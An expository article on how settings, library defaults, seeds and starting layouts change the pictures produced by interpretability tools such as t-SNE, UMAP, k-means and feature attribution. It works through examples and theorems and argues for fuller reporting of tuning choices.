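# How Settings and Tuning Affect Interpretability Tools, and What Should Be Reported About Them

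## What explanation tools approximate, and which settings they need

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained machine learning model arrives at its outputs. Its tools range from software that highlights the words behind a classification to programs that trace a calculation through a language model. Engineers use them to find faults, scientists to learn from a model that predicts well, and auditors to check whether a model relies on something it should not. Most of these tools show a simplified picture of the model, and someone has to choose a number of settings before the software can produce it. Different settings may change the picture and lead a reader to a different conclusion.

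It is hard to explain a neural network without simplifying it. The network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the one before. In a large language model, this internal activity amounts to thousands of numbers per layer for every word or fragment of a word, across dozens of layers. Anyone with access to the model can print them all, but the printout is of little use because one number rarely means anything alone. The information lies in patterns across many numbers, and nobody can picture a space with thousands of dimensions. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines a black box as a formula that is either proprietary or too complicated for any human to understand. A large network fits the second description even when its developer has published every number in it.

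*Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) uses the phrase "approximating representation" for a simplified picture of a model or its data that a tool shows in place of the original. Such a picture keeps some properties of the original and loses others. For example, MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixel values, so it is a point in 784 dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA), an old method for flattening such data, tries to preserve the distances between all pairs of points, while the newer t-SNE focuses on keeping each point close to its nearest neighbours. In a comparison by Rudin and colleagues, PCA leaves the digits overlapping but gives a sense of which digits differ from each other, whereas t-SNE separates the digits but loses the information about scale. Someone who wants to know whether the data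 fall into groups is better off with t-SNE, but should not use it to measure how far apart the groups are.

It can be a mistake to assume that a property of the approximation is also a property of the original. COMPAS is a proprietary program that courts across the United States use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Race was an important variable in an approximation to COMPAS, and Rudin and colleagues argue that the news organisation ProPublica wrongly concluded that race was important in COMPAS itself, beyond age and criminal history. They consider it unclear how COMPAS depends on race.

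### Five kinds of picture and their settings

A setting, or hyperparameter, is a value that the analyst chooses or the software supplies before the method runs. When a program sorts customers into eight groups, the number of groups is a setting, and the program computes which customers belong in each one.

Five kinds of approximating representation are common enough, and different enough in their settings, to treat separately.

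Maps come from dimensionality reduction, which replaces the many numbers describing each item with two or a few, so that each item can be plotted as a dot. The two widely used methods are t-SNE and UMAP.

Clustering sorts items into groups without using labels. The k-means method places a chosen number of centres among the points and assigns each point to the nearest centre.

Feature attribution gives each part of an input, such as a word or a patch of an image, a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. LIME computes these scores by randomly varying the input and fitting a simple stand-in model to the resulting outputs. Integrated gradients measures contributions relative to a reference input called the baseline.

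A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Each feature in the list is called a latent.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researchers who isolated it, carries out a given behaviour.

| Kind | Main settings | Who usually chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Map (t-SNE, UMAP) | Perplexity or number of neighbours; minimum distance between dots; starting layout; seed | Library default, unless the tool's author overrides it |
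| Clusters (k-means) | Number of clusters; starting centres; number of restarts; seed | Tool author or end user for the number of clusters; library default for the rest |
| Feature attribution (LIME, integrated gradients) | Sampling width; number of samples; baseline | Library default or tool author |
| Sparse autoencoder | Number of latents; how strongly training favours few active features; seed | The researchers who train it; later users inherit their choices |
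| Circuit | Threshold for keeping a connection; sample of inputs; what replaces a removed component | The researchers who run the search |

Library defaults matter a lot in the first three rows, because the software runs even if the analyst specifies nothing. In the Python library scikit-learn, *TSNE* has a default perplexity of 30. Perplexity sets roughly how many neighbours count for each point, and the documentation recommends values between 5 and 50 and warns that results can differ significantly. UMAP defaults to 15 neighbours and a minimum distance of 0.1. scikit-learn's *KMeans* defaults to 8 clusters, whatever the data. *Integrated Gradients* in Captum, a library for explaining neural networks, uses a baseline of zeros if the user supplies none. LIME generates 5,000 varied copies of a table row but 1,000 copies of an image. For tables, its sampling width sets how quickly copies lose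 weight as they get further from the original. The default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, so a table with 16 columns gets a width of 3.

These defaults differ between libraries and change over time. Older versions of scikit-learn's t-SNE tool, *sklearn.manifold.TSNE*, started a map from a random layout with a learning rate (the size of the steps by which the program moves the dots) of 200. Since version 1.2, it starts from a PCA layout and sets the learning rate to the number of items divided by 48, or to 50 if that is larger. For the 70,000 digits, this gives about 1,458. NVIDIA's *TSNE*, a version for graphics processors, still starts from a random layout. For k-means, scikit-learn used to run the method from ten different starts and keep the best result, but since version 1.4 it runs the method once. DEEL-AI's implementation of LIME uses 150 samples by default.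 Even an explicit number can mislead, since a learning rate of 200 in scikit-learn equals 800 in several other t-SNE programs, which define the quantity differently. "We used the default settings" is therefore an incomplete description without the library and its version.

A second omission, which is easier to overlook, is the tuning process: what the analyst tried, how many times, and how she chose the final value. A perplexity of 30 may be an untouched default, a number copied from an earlier paper, or the value that gave the most attractive result in forty attempts. The published value is the same in all these cases, but a reader has good reason to trust it less in the last.

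The seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices so that a run can be repeated exactly. Many of these methods are partly random. For example, k-means may choose its starting centres at random, and LIME its varied copies. In a demonstration on the MNIST digits in UMAP's documentation, two runs without a seed produced maps that looked much alike but differed on closer inspection, while two runs with the seed 42 produced identical coordinates. UMAP normally splits its work across several processor threads, and the result depends partly on which thread finishes first, which a seed doesn't control. Setting a seed therefore turns off that part of the parallel work, and the seeded run took 1 minute 54 seconds, compared with 1 minute 5 seconds for an unseeded one.

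### Reproducible and robust

A seed makes it possible to obtain the same picture again, but it doesn't show whether the picture supports the conclusion. Researchers have separate words for these two properties. The Turing Way, a handbook on research practice, calls a result reproducible when the same analysis steps on the same dataset consistently give the same answer, and robust when a different analysis of the same dataset gives a similar or identical answer. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), which came out of a programme at the NeurIPS conference, adopts the same distinction. For explanation tools, it helps to extend "robust" to cover other defensible settings, other seeds and other samples of data, although The Turing Way calls results that hold on new data "replicable".

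Let *E* = *T*(*M*, *D*, *s*, *r*) be the picture that a tool *T* produces from a model *M* and data *D* under settings *s* and seed *r*. The picture is reproducible if running *T* again with the same *M*, *D*, *s* and *r* gives the same *E*. A conclusion drawn from *E* is robust if a reader would also draw it from the pictures that *T* produces under other reasonable values of *s*, *r* and *D*.

Suppose an analyst records the internal activity of an animal-recognition model for 2,000 photographs of dogs and draws a t-SNE map of it at perplexity 30 with seed 42. The dots form two clusters, and she writes that the model has two separate notions of a dog. She publishes the photographs, model, code, library version and both settings, and a colleague reproduces her map exactly. But the published files don't show whether the clusters would also appear with seed 43 or at perplexity 50, which is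 also within the recommended range. If the clusters merge at perplexity 50, the apparent split was partly a product of the perplexity setting. If they persist across the recommended range and over twenty seeds, her claim is better supported, though a different mapping method might still not show them. The colleague would also like to know how many maps she looked at before choosing this one.

The UMAP documentation quotes Vito Zanotelli's remark that setting a seed is like "signing a waiver" declaring that one has tested enough to know that the randomness does not affect the main conclusions. Setting a seed is not in itself evidence that anyone ran those tests.

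Researchers have to reproduce an analysis before testing its robustness. Otherwise, a changed result could come from the new analytical choice or from a mistake in copying the original analysis. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), which uses AI agents to re-examine published findings, admits only fully reproduced findings to its robustness analysis. It then changes one analytical choice and keeps the rest of the analysis fixed.

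The formula also separates the tool's settings from the model's. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) keeps the explanation method fixed and varies the model, *M*. It trains a model repeatedly, under choices that a careful practitioner could defend, and tests whether the resulting attributions describe one explanation or several. Keeping the model fixed and varying the tool's settings is in one respect more awkward, because any disagreement between the explanations must then come from the tool or the data sample.

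### Tuning without a right answer

Finding the best settings might settle such disagreements. Developers of predictive models do this routinely. The developer of a spam filter, for example, sets aside some labelled messages, trains the filter on the rest under various settings, and keeps the settings that classify the held-out messages most accurately. Developers can disagree about whether blocking a legitimate message is worse than letting spam through, but the labels exist independently of the filter.

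An explanation usually has no correct labels to check it against. Rudin and colleagues make this point about dimensionality reduction, where a method often has dozens of settings. Nobody has a correct map to compare the output with, and an analyst who already knew the structure of the data would have less need of one. Tuning therefore takes many runs and someone who understands both the subject and the algorithm. In their example from biology, researchers map measurements of gene activity in single cells, hoping to discover unknown subtypes, and a cluster appears. It may be a new kind of cell or an artefact of poorly chosen settings, and the researchers cannot tell which by looking at the original high-dimensional data. Laboratory work might settle the question, but checking every spurious cluster that way would waste a great deal of time.

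The difficulty extends to patterns that a network discovers internally. Rudin and colleagues describe a network that predicts whether an engineered material will block certain frequencies. In many cases even materials scientists do not know which patterns in the material matter, so they cannot evaluate the ones the network finds. Photographs are easier to evaluate, because people can check whether a method recovers objects they have already labelled. But most annotations cover only objects, so correctly isolating a room's lighting or the style of its furniture would not raise a method's score on those labels.

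Analysts have to use substitutes for the right answer. One is the error that a method minimises, but it often cannot be used to compare settings. In k-means, the error is the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. Extra centres can only lower the best achievable sum, which reaches zero when every point has its own centre, so this criterion alone always favours more clusters. For stand-in models, analysts can also use fidelity, the agreement between the explanation and the model. LIME reports how well its stand-in fits the model's outputs, but the sampling width determines how much each varied copy counts in that fit, so changing the width changes the test as well as the explanation.

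*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, lists sensitivity to settings as a separate measure, computed from how similar the explanations of the same input are under different settings. It also describes how Graziani and colleagues use this to choose a setting, by adjusting it step by step and looking for the region where the explanations stop changing. This is a sensible way to avoid explanations that depend on an accidental choice of setting, but it cannot show that an explanation is correct, since a method that returned the same scores for every model would also pass.

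Many practitioners instead compare explanations with expert knowledge. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) reports a survey in which 46.5% of respondents had done so. This comparison works best when experts already know what the model should be doing. If the model has learned something unfamiliar, or relies on a shortcut that no expert would expect, the comparison can lead an analyst to discard the settings that would have revealed it.

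The same paper counts the formal definition of an explanation among the field's open questions. Without an agreed definition, two analysts can tune the same tool with equal care, one for stability and the other for agreement with experts, and end up with different settings and different pictures of the same model. Neither has made a mistake, but a reader could not tell from the published settings alone that the analysts had different goals.

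## How t-SNE and UMAP settings change a map of the data

Eleven points can all be the same distance from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can on a flat page. Any program that draws high-dimensional data as a map therefore has to distort some of the distances. In t-SNE and UMAP, most of the error is in the longer distances. Their settings determine how many neighbours count as close, how tightly points can pack together and where the points start. A reader can mistake the effect of any of these settings for structure in the data.

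### How t-SNE builds a map

*Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced the method. It converts distances into affinities and then looks for a flat layout with similar affinities. Each point *i* divides a total affinity of 1 among all the other points, with larger shares for nearer ones. The share that goes to point *j* is

*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−*d*ᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

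where *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the two points in the original data, the sum runs over every point *k* other than *i*, and σᵢ is a width specific to point *i*. A small width concentrates the affinity on the nearest neighbours, and a large one spreads it out. Each point needs its own width because data are usually denser in some regions than in others.

The analyst chooses one perplexity, and the program searches for the width that produces it at each point. Perplexity is 2 to the power of *H*, where *H* = −Σⱼ *p*(*j*|*i*) log₂ *p*(*j*|*i*) is the entropy of the shares in bits. A point that divides its affinity equally among 30 others has a perplexity of 30, so people read the setting as an effective number of neighbours.

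Suppose a point has only four neighbours, two at squared distance 1 and two at squared distance 9. The perplexity would be 2 if the near pair had all the affinity, and 4 if all four neighbours had equal shares. At perplexity 3, the width is about 1.5 and the far pair gets about 14% of the affinity. At perplexity 3.9, the width is about 3 and the far pair gets about 39%. Raising the perplexity therefore pulls the far pair much more strongly towards the point on the map, even though the data are the same.

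The program then averages the affinities in the two directions and divides by the number of points *n*, giving *p*ᵢⱼ = (*p*(*j*|*i*) + *p*(*i*|*j*)) / (2*n*), so that all the affinities add up to 1. This also gives every point a total affinity of at least 1/(2*n*), however remote it is. Van der Maaten and Hinton explain that without this minimum, an outlier's position would hardly affect the error, and its dot could end up almost anywhere.

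Dots on the map have affinities too, but the formula is different:

*q*ᵢⱼ = (1 + *m*ᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + *m*ₖₗ²)⁻¹

where *m*ᵢⱼ is the distance between two dots and the sum covers all pairs. This curve falls off much more slowly than the one for the original data. A page has far less room at moderate distances than a ten-dimensional space, so moderately distant points have to move outwards, and the slower curve lets them do so at little cost. It also allows gaps to open between clusters. Some of the white space on a t-SNE map therefore comes from the choice of curve.

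t-SNE minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log(*p*ᵢⱼ / *q*ᵢⱼ), which penalises a layout heavily for separating two close neighbours but only lightly for putting two distant points side by side. Adjacent dots may therefore represent items that are not especially similar.

To reduce the error, the program starts from an initial layout and moves the dots in small steps. The original version drew the starting positions at random near the centre of the map. It also multiplied every *p*ᵢⱼ by 4 for the first 50 of its 1,000 steps, a trick called early exaggeration. The extra attraction pulls natural clusters into tight clumps, which leaves empty space for the clumps to move past one another. Early exaggeration is also a setting, and its usual value has changed. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, cite a later, widely used implementation that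 multiplies by 12 for 250 steps.

### UMAP's neighbour count and minimum distance

UMAP starts by building a network. In the version that McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, describe, the program links each point to its *k* nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight of

*w* = exp(−(*d* − ρ) / σ)

where *d* is the distance to the neighbour and ρ the distance to the nearest one. The nearest neighbour therefore always has a weight of 1. The program chooses σ separately for each point so that its weights add up to log₂ *k*.

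Suppose a point's neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and so on. With *k* = 4, the first four neighbours have weights of 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, and the fifth has none. With *k* = 8, the same four have weights of 1, 0.68, 0.47 and 0.32, and four more neighbours are linked to the point. Raising the neighbour count therefore adds new links and strengthens the existing links to all but the nearest neighbour.

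If the link between two points has weight *a* when calculated from one point and a different weight *b* when calculated from the other, UMAP combines them into *a* + *b* − *ab*, which is at least as large as either. It then lays out the network by pulling linked dots together and pushing each dot away from a random sample of the others.

McInnes and colleagues describe the neighbour count as a trade-off. A small count preserves fine detail but tends to break the network into disconnected pieces, while a large one shows the broad arrangement but averages out the detail. They demonstrate the risk of small counts with points scattered uniformly at random through a cube. These points have no groups, but at low neighbour counts UMAP shows random variation in the sample as fine structure.

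The minimum distance affects only the layout, not the network. It sets the separation below which moving two linked dots closer no longer improves the layout. Low values produce dense clumps, and high values spread the dots out. McInnes and colleagues call it "an essentially aesthetic parameter", which is a fair description of its role in the calculation, but it may also affect how readers interpret the map. Someone who takes compact clusters as a sign that the groups are sharply distinct could be responding to an author's choice of 0.1 rather than 0.5.

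### Perplexity and the structure that appears

According to van der Maaten and Hinton, the performance of SNE, the predecessor of t-SNE, is fairly robust to changes in perplexity. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Distill, 2016), Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson tested t-SNE's sensitivity on small artificial datasets with known structure. When the data had two widely separated clusters, the maps showed both at every perplexity they tried in the recommended range of 5 to 50, although the clusters' shapes varied a lot. The maps preserved other kinds of structure less well.

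One test used 500 points drawn from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions. At perplexity 2, the t-SNE map showed dramatic clusters, although the data had none. At perplexity 30, it showed an even spread of dots, which is close to the truth because points from such a cloud lie almost uniformly on a sphere. An analyst who adjusted the perplexity until structure appeared would probably have stopped at 2.

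Distances between clusters were also unreliable within the recommended range. Wattenberg and colleagues placed three clusters of 50 points so that one pair was five times as far apart as another. At perplexity 50, the map showed this arrangement, but at lower values the clusters looked equally spaced. When they increased each cluster to 200 points, none of the perplexities they tried showed it well. The same perplexity covers a smaller fraction of a larger dataset, so a reported value of 30 is hard to interpret without the number of points.

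The size of a cluster on the map is no more informative. In one of their tests, a cluster ten times as spread out as another came out about equally large. This happens because t-SNE gives points in sparse regions larger widths, which cancels most of the difference in density. Changing the perplexity is unlikely to fix this, because t-SNE makes this adjustment at every perplexity.

Perplexity also affected how much the maps varied from run to run. For points along a knotted loop in three dimensions, two of five runs at perplexity 2 produced a circle, and the other three each produced a different broken shape. Five runs at perplexity 50 looked identical apart from rotation and reflection. Testing several seeds at one perplexity therefore doesn't show how stable the map is at another.

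In a footnote, van der Maaten and Hinton defend picking the best map after several runs. They consider it much less problematic than picking the predictive model with the best test score, because a map is meant to show the structure in the data at hand and doesn't need to generalise. This seems right for an analyst who repeats a run at one perplexity and keeps the layout with the lowest error. But the error can't be used to choose between perplexities, because changing the perplexity changes the *p*ᵢⱼ that the layout has to match. In practice the analyst chooses by eye, and would usually have picked the map that showed clusters in the random cloud.

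### Where the dots start

In 2019, Becht and colleagues compared t-SNE and UMAP on single-cell measurements and argued that UMAP preserves the overall arrangement of the data better and gives more consistent results. Kobak and Linderman re-examined the comparison in 2021, in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, and noticed that the programs had started from different layouts. The t-SNE program had placed its dots at random, while UMAP had started from Laplacian eigenmaps, a method that can often produce an accurate overall layout by itself.

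Kobak and Linderman reran the published code with the two missing combinations, UMAP from a random start and t-SNE from a PCA layout, on the three datasets, which each contained between 320,000 and 820,000 cells. They used the original study's two measures. The first is the correlation between distances in the data and distances on the map. The second is the correlation between cells' coordinates on a map of the full dataset and their coordinates on a map of 200,000 randomly chosen cells.

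| Method and start | Distances preserved, three datasets | Layout repeated on a subsample, three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.70, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98, 0.49 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41, 0.38, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.22 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59, 0.66, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.32, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.06 |

The initialization made far more difference than the choice between t-SNE and UMAP. The earlier conclusion about the two algorithms had depended on a software default that the original study did not investigate.

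To test the effect of starting positions, Kobak and Linderman sampled 7,000 points from a circle with a little noise and left every other setting at its default. Both programs drew a circle from an informative start, but from a random start t-SNE drew a knot and UMAP drew a tangled web with several tears. The forces in both programs pull close neighbours together but barely depend on the overall arrangement, so a loop that starts tangled tends to stay tangled.

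They recommend informative starts as the default for both methods, and scikit-learn later made a PCA layout its default start for t-SNE, following the same reasoning. In their table, however, t-SNE from a PCA start repeated its layout almost perfectly on the third dataset (0.92) but preserved distances poorly (0.28). PCA gives nearly the same layout for two large samples of the same data, so the final maps also agree, even when they misrepresent distances.

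### What a clustered map proves

Many analysts use these maps to look for groups. This is justified only if two separate claims are true: the map shows the groups that exist in the data, and it doesn't show groups that don't exist.

Mathematicians have proved versions of the first claim. Linderman and Steinerberger's theorem, which covers the early exaggeration phase, requires that any two points in the same cluster have an affinity of at least 1/(10*nm*), where *m* is the size of the cluster. It also requires that the exaggeration factor multiplied by the step size fall within a certain range, and that the dots start close to the centre. Each cluster then contracts exponentially fast into a small ball, which is smaller when the cluster's points have less affinity to other clusters. The common choice of factor 12 and step size 200 falls within the required range up to roughly 20,000 points,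 beyond which contraction slows down.

The proof works for any starting layout that is small enough. This is consistent with the results on starting positions, because the proof covers only which dots end up together, while a random start tends to scramble where the clusters lie relative to one another. The proof also doesn't completely rule out two clusters landing in the same place, although the authors consider this extremely unlikely from a random start.

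Arora and colleagues (2018) proved a more general guarantee that covers data drawn from well-separated log-concave distributions, such as Gaussians. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) cites experiments by Yang and colleagues in which t-SNE failed to show clear clusters in real datasets, even after reasonable tuning. Those datasets did not meet the theorem's separation conditions.

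Their own results on the second claim are negative, and the main idea takes only a few lines. Add the same constant *C* to every squared distance in a dataset. Each term in the formula for *p*(*j*|*i*) becomes

exp(−(*d*² + *C*) / 2σ²) = exp(−*C* / 2σ²) × exp(−*d*² / 2σ²)

The factor exp(−*C* / 2σ²) is the same for every neighbour of a given point. It multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The shares and their entropy are therefore unchanged at any width, and the search for a given perplexity finds the same width as before. t-SNE uses only these affinities from the data, so the error it minimises is also unchanged.

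In the earlier example, adding 100 to the squared distances 1 and 9 gives 101 and 109. The distances are now about 10.05 and 10.44, so the far pair is about 1.04 times as distant as the near pair, down from 3 times. At perplexity 3, the far pair still gets 14% of the affinity.

Such a dataset always exists, and we can construct one by giving each point its own new dimension and shifting the point along it by the square root of 50. Any two points then differ in two of the new dimensions, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to the squared distance between them.

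Bergam and colleagues prove theorems about this using the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well separated clusters are. For each point, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two, and the dataset's score is the average over all points. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a dataset score near 0 means the clusters are barely separated. If *a* is the near pair's distance in the example and *b* is the far pair's, the point's score is (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. Adding 100 lowers it to 0.04.

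By Theorem 3, for any dataset divided into clusters of at least two points and any ε between 0 and 1, there is another dataset with exactly the same set of possible t-SNE maps but a silhouette score ε times the original's. A "possible map" is a layout where the gradient of the error is zero, so the program has no direction in which to move the dots. By a corollary, a map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with any score between 0 and 1.

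Theorem 5 establishes the opposite failure: for any two maps that t-SNE could produce for *n* points, however different, there are two datasets that produce them and whose corresponding squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. The proof uses the same shift. Adding a large constant to every squared distance and then scaling them all down brings any dataset as close as desired to one in which all points are equally far apart, without changing its map. Every possible map can therefore be produced by a dataset whose points are almost equidistant. Bergam and colleagues started from 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by about 1%, and obtained strikingly different maps.

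Both theorems hold at every perplexity. Whether an analyst reports a perplexity of 30 or shows maps at 5, 30 and 50, a strongly clustered dataset and its weakly clustered counterpart would still produce the same map at each setting. She can remove this ambiguity by measuring the original data, but not by disclosing or tuning perplexity. The silhouette score is one such measurement, and it takes little enough computation to report beside the map.

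The counterpart is also easy to build for real data. Bergam and colleagues took PBMC3k, a single-cell dataset with 2,638 points in 50 dimensions. They shrank all the squared distances, added 1 to each and computed coordinates to fit the result. On a t-SNE map, this "impostor" is nearly indistinguishable from the original, but a plot of its distances shows far weaker clusters.

The result weakens but does not disappear when analysts reduce their data with PCA before running t-SNE, as many do, or use UMAP instead. After PCA, the invariance is no longer exact, but in tests on artificial data, datasets with very different degrees of clustering still gave similar maps. UMAP's map of the impostor looked much like its map of the original, although the clusters changed places. UMAP's weights depend on the difference between plain distances, *d* − ρ, so a constant cancels exactly only if it is added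 to the distances rather than to their squares.

The negative theorems do not contradict the guarantees. Linderman and Steinerberger define a cluster by its affinities, and an impostor has the same affinities as the original, so their theorem applies equally to both. An impostor also keeps the order of the distances, so each point's neighbours rank the same from nearest to farthest. The groups on its map are real in the sense that their members are closer to one another than to outsiders, but the map doesn't show how much closer.

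How serious this is depends on the source of the constant. Independent noise in thousands of measurements adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. If the constant comes from such noise, t-SNE has filtered it out and recovered groups that the raw distances obscured, a benefit that Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. If it reflects real differences between individual items, the map has exaggerated a slight tendency into what look like separate kinds. The map is identical in both cases, so an analyst needs independent knowledge of the noise to tell which one applies.

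### The argument over single-cell maps

Biologists, who use these maps to identify cell types, have argued about the same problem. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023), Chari and Pachter argued that t-SNE and UMAP are unreliable tools for exploring data. Their evidence, as Bergam and colleagues summarise it, was that maps of single-cell data severely distort distances and often misrepresent neighbourhoods and clusters. Lause, Berens and Kobak replied in 2024 that these conclusions depended on inadequate measures of quality. They agreed that the maps do not preserve high-dimensional distances, but found that the maps preserve neighbourhoods and known cell classes well enough to be biologically useful.

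Earlier results fit the reply's distinction between distances and neighbourhoods. Even with informative starts, the distance correlations that Kobak and Linderman measured ranged from 0.28 to 0.70, which is too low to read a distance off the map. Maps can preserve neighbourhoods better. van der Maaten and Hinton classified handwritten digits by copying the label of the nearest other image. The error rate was 5.75% with the original pixel values and 5.13% with the two coordinates of a map made by a variant of t-SNE. This result may not carry over to cell data, because digits form ten fairly distinct groups, while many cell populations shade into one another. A theorem by Snoeck and colleagues, which Bergam and colleagues cite, also shows that any method that maps data into a fixed small number of dimensions misrepresents neighbourhoods for almost all inputs.

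The reply is a convincing defence of using a map to find which cells resemble each other. It does not support concluding that two cell types are sharply distinct because a wide gap separates them on the map, and the later impostor dataset makes that conclusion harder to defend. A biologist who suspects a new subtype could check the gap against distances in the original data before planning laboratory work based on it.

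### A map of a language model's activity

Researchers also use t-SNE and UMAP to inspect the internal activity of language models. Bergam and colleagues took 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics: business, entertainment, politics, sport and technology. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, converted each article into 1,024 numbers, which t-SNE used to place the article as a dot on a map. Someone looking at such a map might want to know whether the model's activity separates the topics. The silhouette score of the dots, computed with the true topics as clusters, roughly measures how clearly the map separates them.

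They then added 220 artificial points, about 10% of the data, and scored only the original articles. The score could fall by half. Each added point was a blend of a large group's centre and ten random articles, which placed it between topics. In many dimensions, a point near the middle of the data can be the nearest neighbour of a large share of the other points. Affinity that would otherwise link articles on the same topic then goes to that point instead. In a simpler test with 400 points in two clusters, a single added point at the centre destroyed the clustered picture. Lowering the perplexity strengthens the effect.

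These additions were designed to disrupt the map, and a normal collection of articles may contain nothing as disruptive. Even so, the choice of texts can affect a map as much as perplexity does. A reader would want to know if an analyst removed a batch of short or generic articles before drawing the map.

By contrast, adding 1,100 extreme outliers, about half as many points as there were articles, left the topics as clear as before, and the outliers blended into the existing clusters. This happens because t-SNE gives every point a minimum affinity of 1/(2*n*), which pulls even the most remote point towards the others. Bergam and colleagues prove that in a final t-SNE map of any large dataset, no point can be further from the rest than about 3.3 times the width of the rest. In practice the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times that width. On a sample of 5,050 financial records that included 50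 frauds, t-SNE mixed the frauds with ordinary transactions, while PCA kept most of them apart. t-SNE maps are therefore unsuitable for finding inputs that a model represents unusually.

### Checking individual dots

*Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (Liu, Ma and Zhong, 2025) introduces a way to find parts of a map that may be unreliable. t-SNE and UMAP position all the dots together, so they have no formula for placing a new item. The paper's LOO-map (from "leave-one-out") keeps the existing dots fixed, adds one new item and finds the position that minimises the error for that item alone. This is valid only if one extra item barely moves the others. In tests with 5,000 points, removing a point changed the layout by about 3% to 4%.

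With this tool, an analyst can move an imaginary item gradually through the data and watch where its dot goes. Liu and colleagues moved one in a straight line between the centres of two overlapping clusters. Just before the midpoint, moving the item 1% of the way made its dot jump from one cluster to the other. The map therefore places items in the region of overlap firmly in one cluster or the other, which falsely suggests that their membership is clear. They also found that at low perplexity the error had many small dips in which dots became stuck, which broke the map into spurious fragments.

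They propose a score for each fault. The perturbation score measures how far a dot moves when its item changes moderately, and identifies items whose cluster membership is less certain than it looks. The singularity score measures sensitivity to extremely small changes and detects fragmentation.

To test the perturbation score, they ran an image classifier on its usual photographs of objects, such as trucks and deer, and on pictures of textures it had not seen in training. On the t-SNE map of the classifier's internal features, some textures appeared inside the compact clusters for trucks, deer and cars. The score separated these misplaced textures from genuine cluster members with an average accuracy of 0.75, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A score this accurate is useful for flagging suspicious points but would still make many errors.

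The singularity score is meant to help analysts choose a perplexity. As perplexity rises, the highest scores fall quickly and then level off, and Liu and colleagues suggest a value around the bend in that curve. Analysts can state this criterion and others can repeat it, which is a clear improvement on choosing by eye. The score doesn't address the ambiguity in Theorem 3, which exists at every perplexity, and Liu and colleagues note that their scores may miss distortions from the starting layout or other settings.

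Other diagnostics also recommend a perplexity, but their recommendations differ. On one dataset from mouse brains, the singularity score led to 95, DynamicViz to 10, EMBEDR to 145, and scDEED to 10 or 145, depending on which of its two rules the analyst followed. Liu and colleagues judge 10 too low because the map breaks into fragments. When they measured how well the maps preserved neighbourhoods, 145 did slightly better than their own choice of 95 (0.42 against 0.41). Since published procedures can lead to perplexities more than a factor of ten apart, a paper should name the procedure as well as the perplexity.

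## How the number of clusters and the starting point change the groups found

A clustering method assigns every item to a group, whereas readers of a map have to judge for themselves where one group ends and the next begins. The group labels depend on how many groups the analyst asked for, how the program measures distance and, in many methods, where the search started, even though they look more definite than dots on a map.

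### How k-means forms groups

In *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, Schubert (2022) describes k-means as the most used and most taught clustering method. The analyst chooses the number of groups, *k*, and the program picks *k* starting centres. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until no point changes group. Neither step can increase the squared error, and there are only finitely many ways to divide the points, so the program eventually stops, but it may not stop at the best division.

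For example, six points might lie on a line at 0, 1, 5, 6, 10 and 11. With *k* = 3, the best division gives each neighbouring pair its own group, and the squared error is 1.5. With *k* = 2, the best division puts the middle pair with either the left pair or the right pair. If it joins the left pair, the centres are 3 and 10.5 and the error is 26.5. Joining the right pair gives the same error, because the two solutions are mirror images.

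The starting centres determine which of these groupings the program finds. From 0 and 1, the program first puts 0 in its own group and the other five points in the second, which moves the centres to 0 and 6.6. Point 1 is now closer to the centre at 0, so it joins that group, and the program stops with {0, 1} and {5, 6, 10, 11}. From 10 and 11, it stops with {0, 1, 5, 6} and {10, 11}. From 0 and 11, it splits the middle pair and stops with {0, 1, 5} and {6, 10, 11}, which has an error of 28.

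Analysts often run k-means from several starts and keep the result with the lowest error. This would rule out the third solution, but not either of the other two, because their errors are equal. Of the 15 possible pairs of starting points, five lead to each of the two best solutions and three lead to the worse one. For the remaining two pairs, the result depends on how the program breaks a tie. The points grouped with 5 and 6 therefore depend on the seed, and the reported error does not show that another solution was equally good.

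By default, scikit-learn uses a starting method called k-means++, which picks centres at random but favours points far from the centres already picked. This usually helps, although in the example the two most distant points, 0 and 11, lead to the worst solution. The default number of starts depends on the starting method. scikit-learn runs k-means++ once and purely random starts ten times. NVIDIA's k-means program defaults to a single run of a variant called scalable k-means++, but it runs ordinary k-means++ ten times. "k-means++ with the default number of starts" can therefore mean one run or ten, depending on the library.

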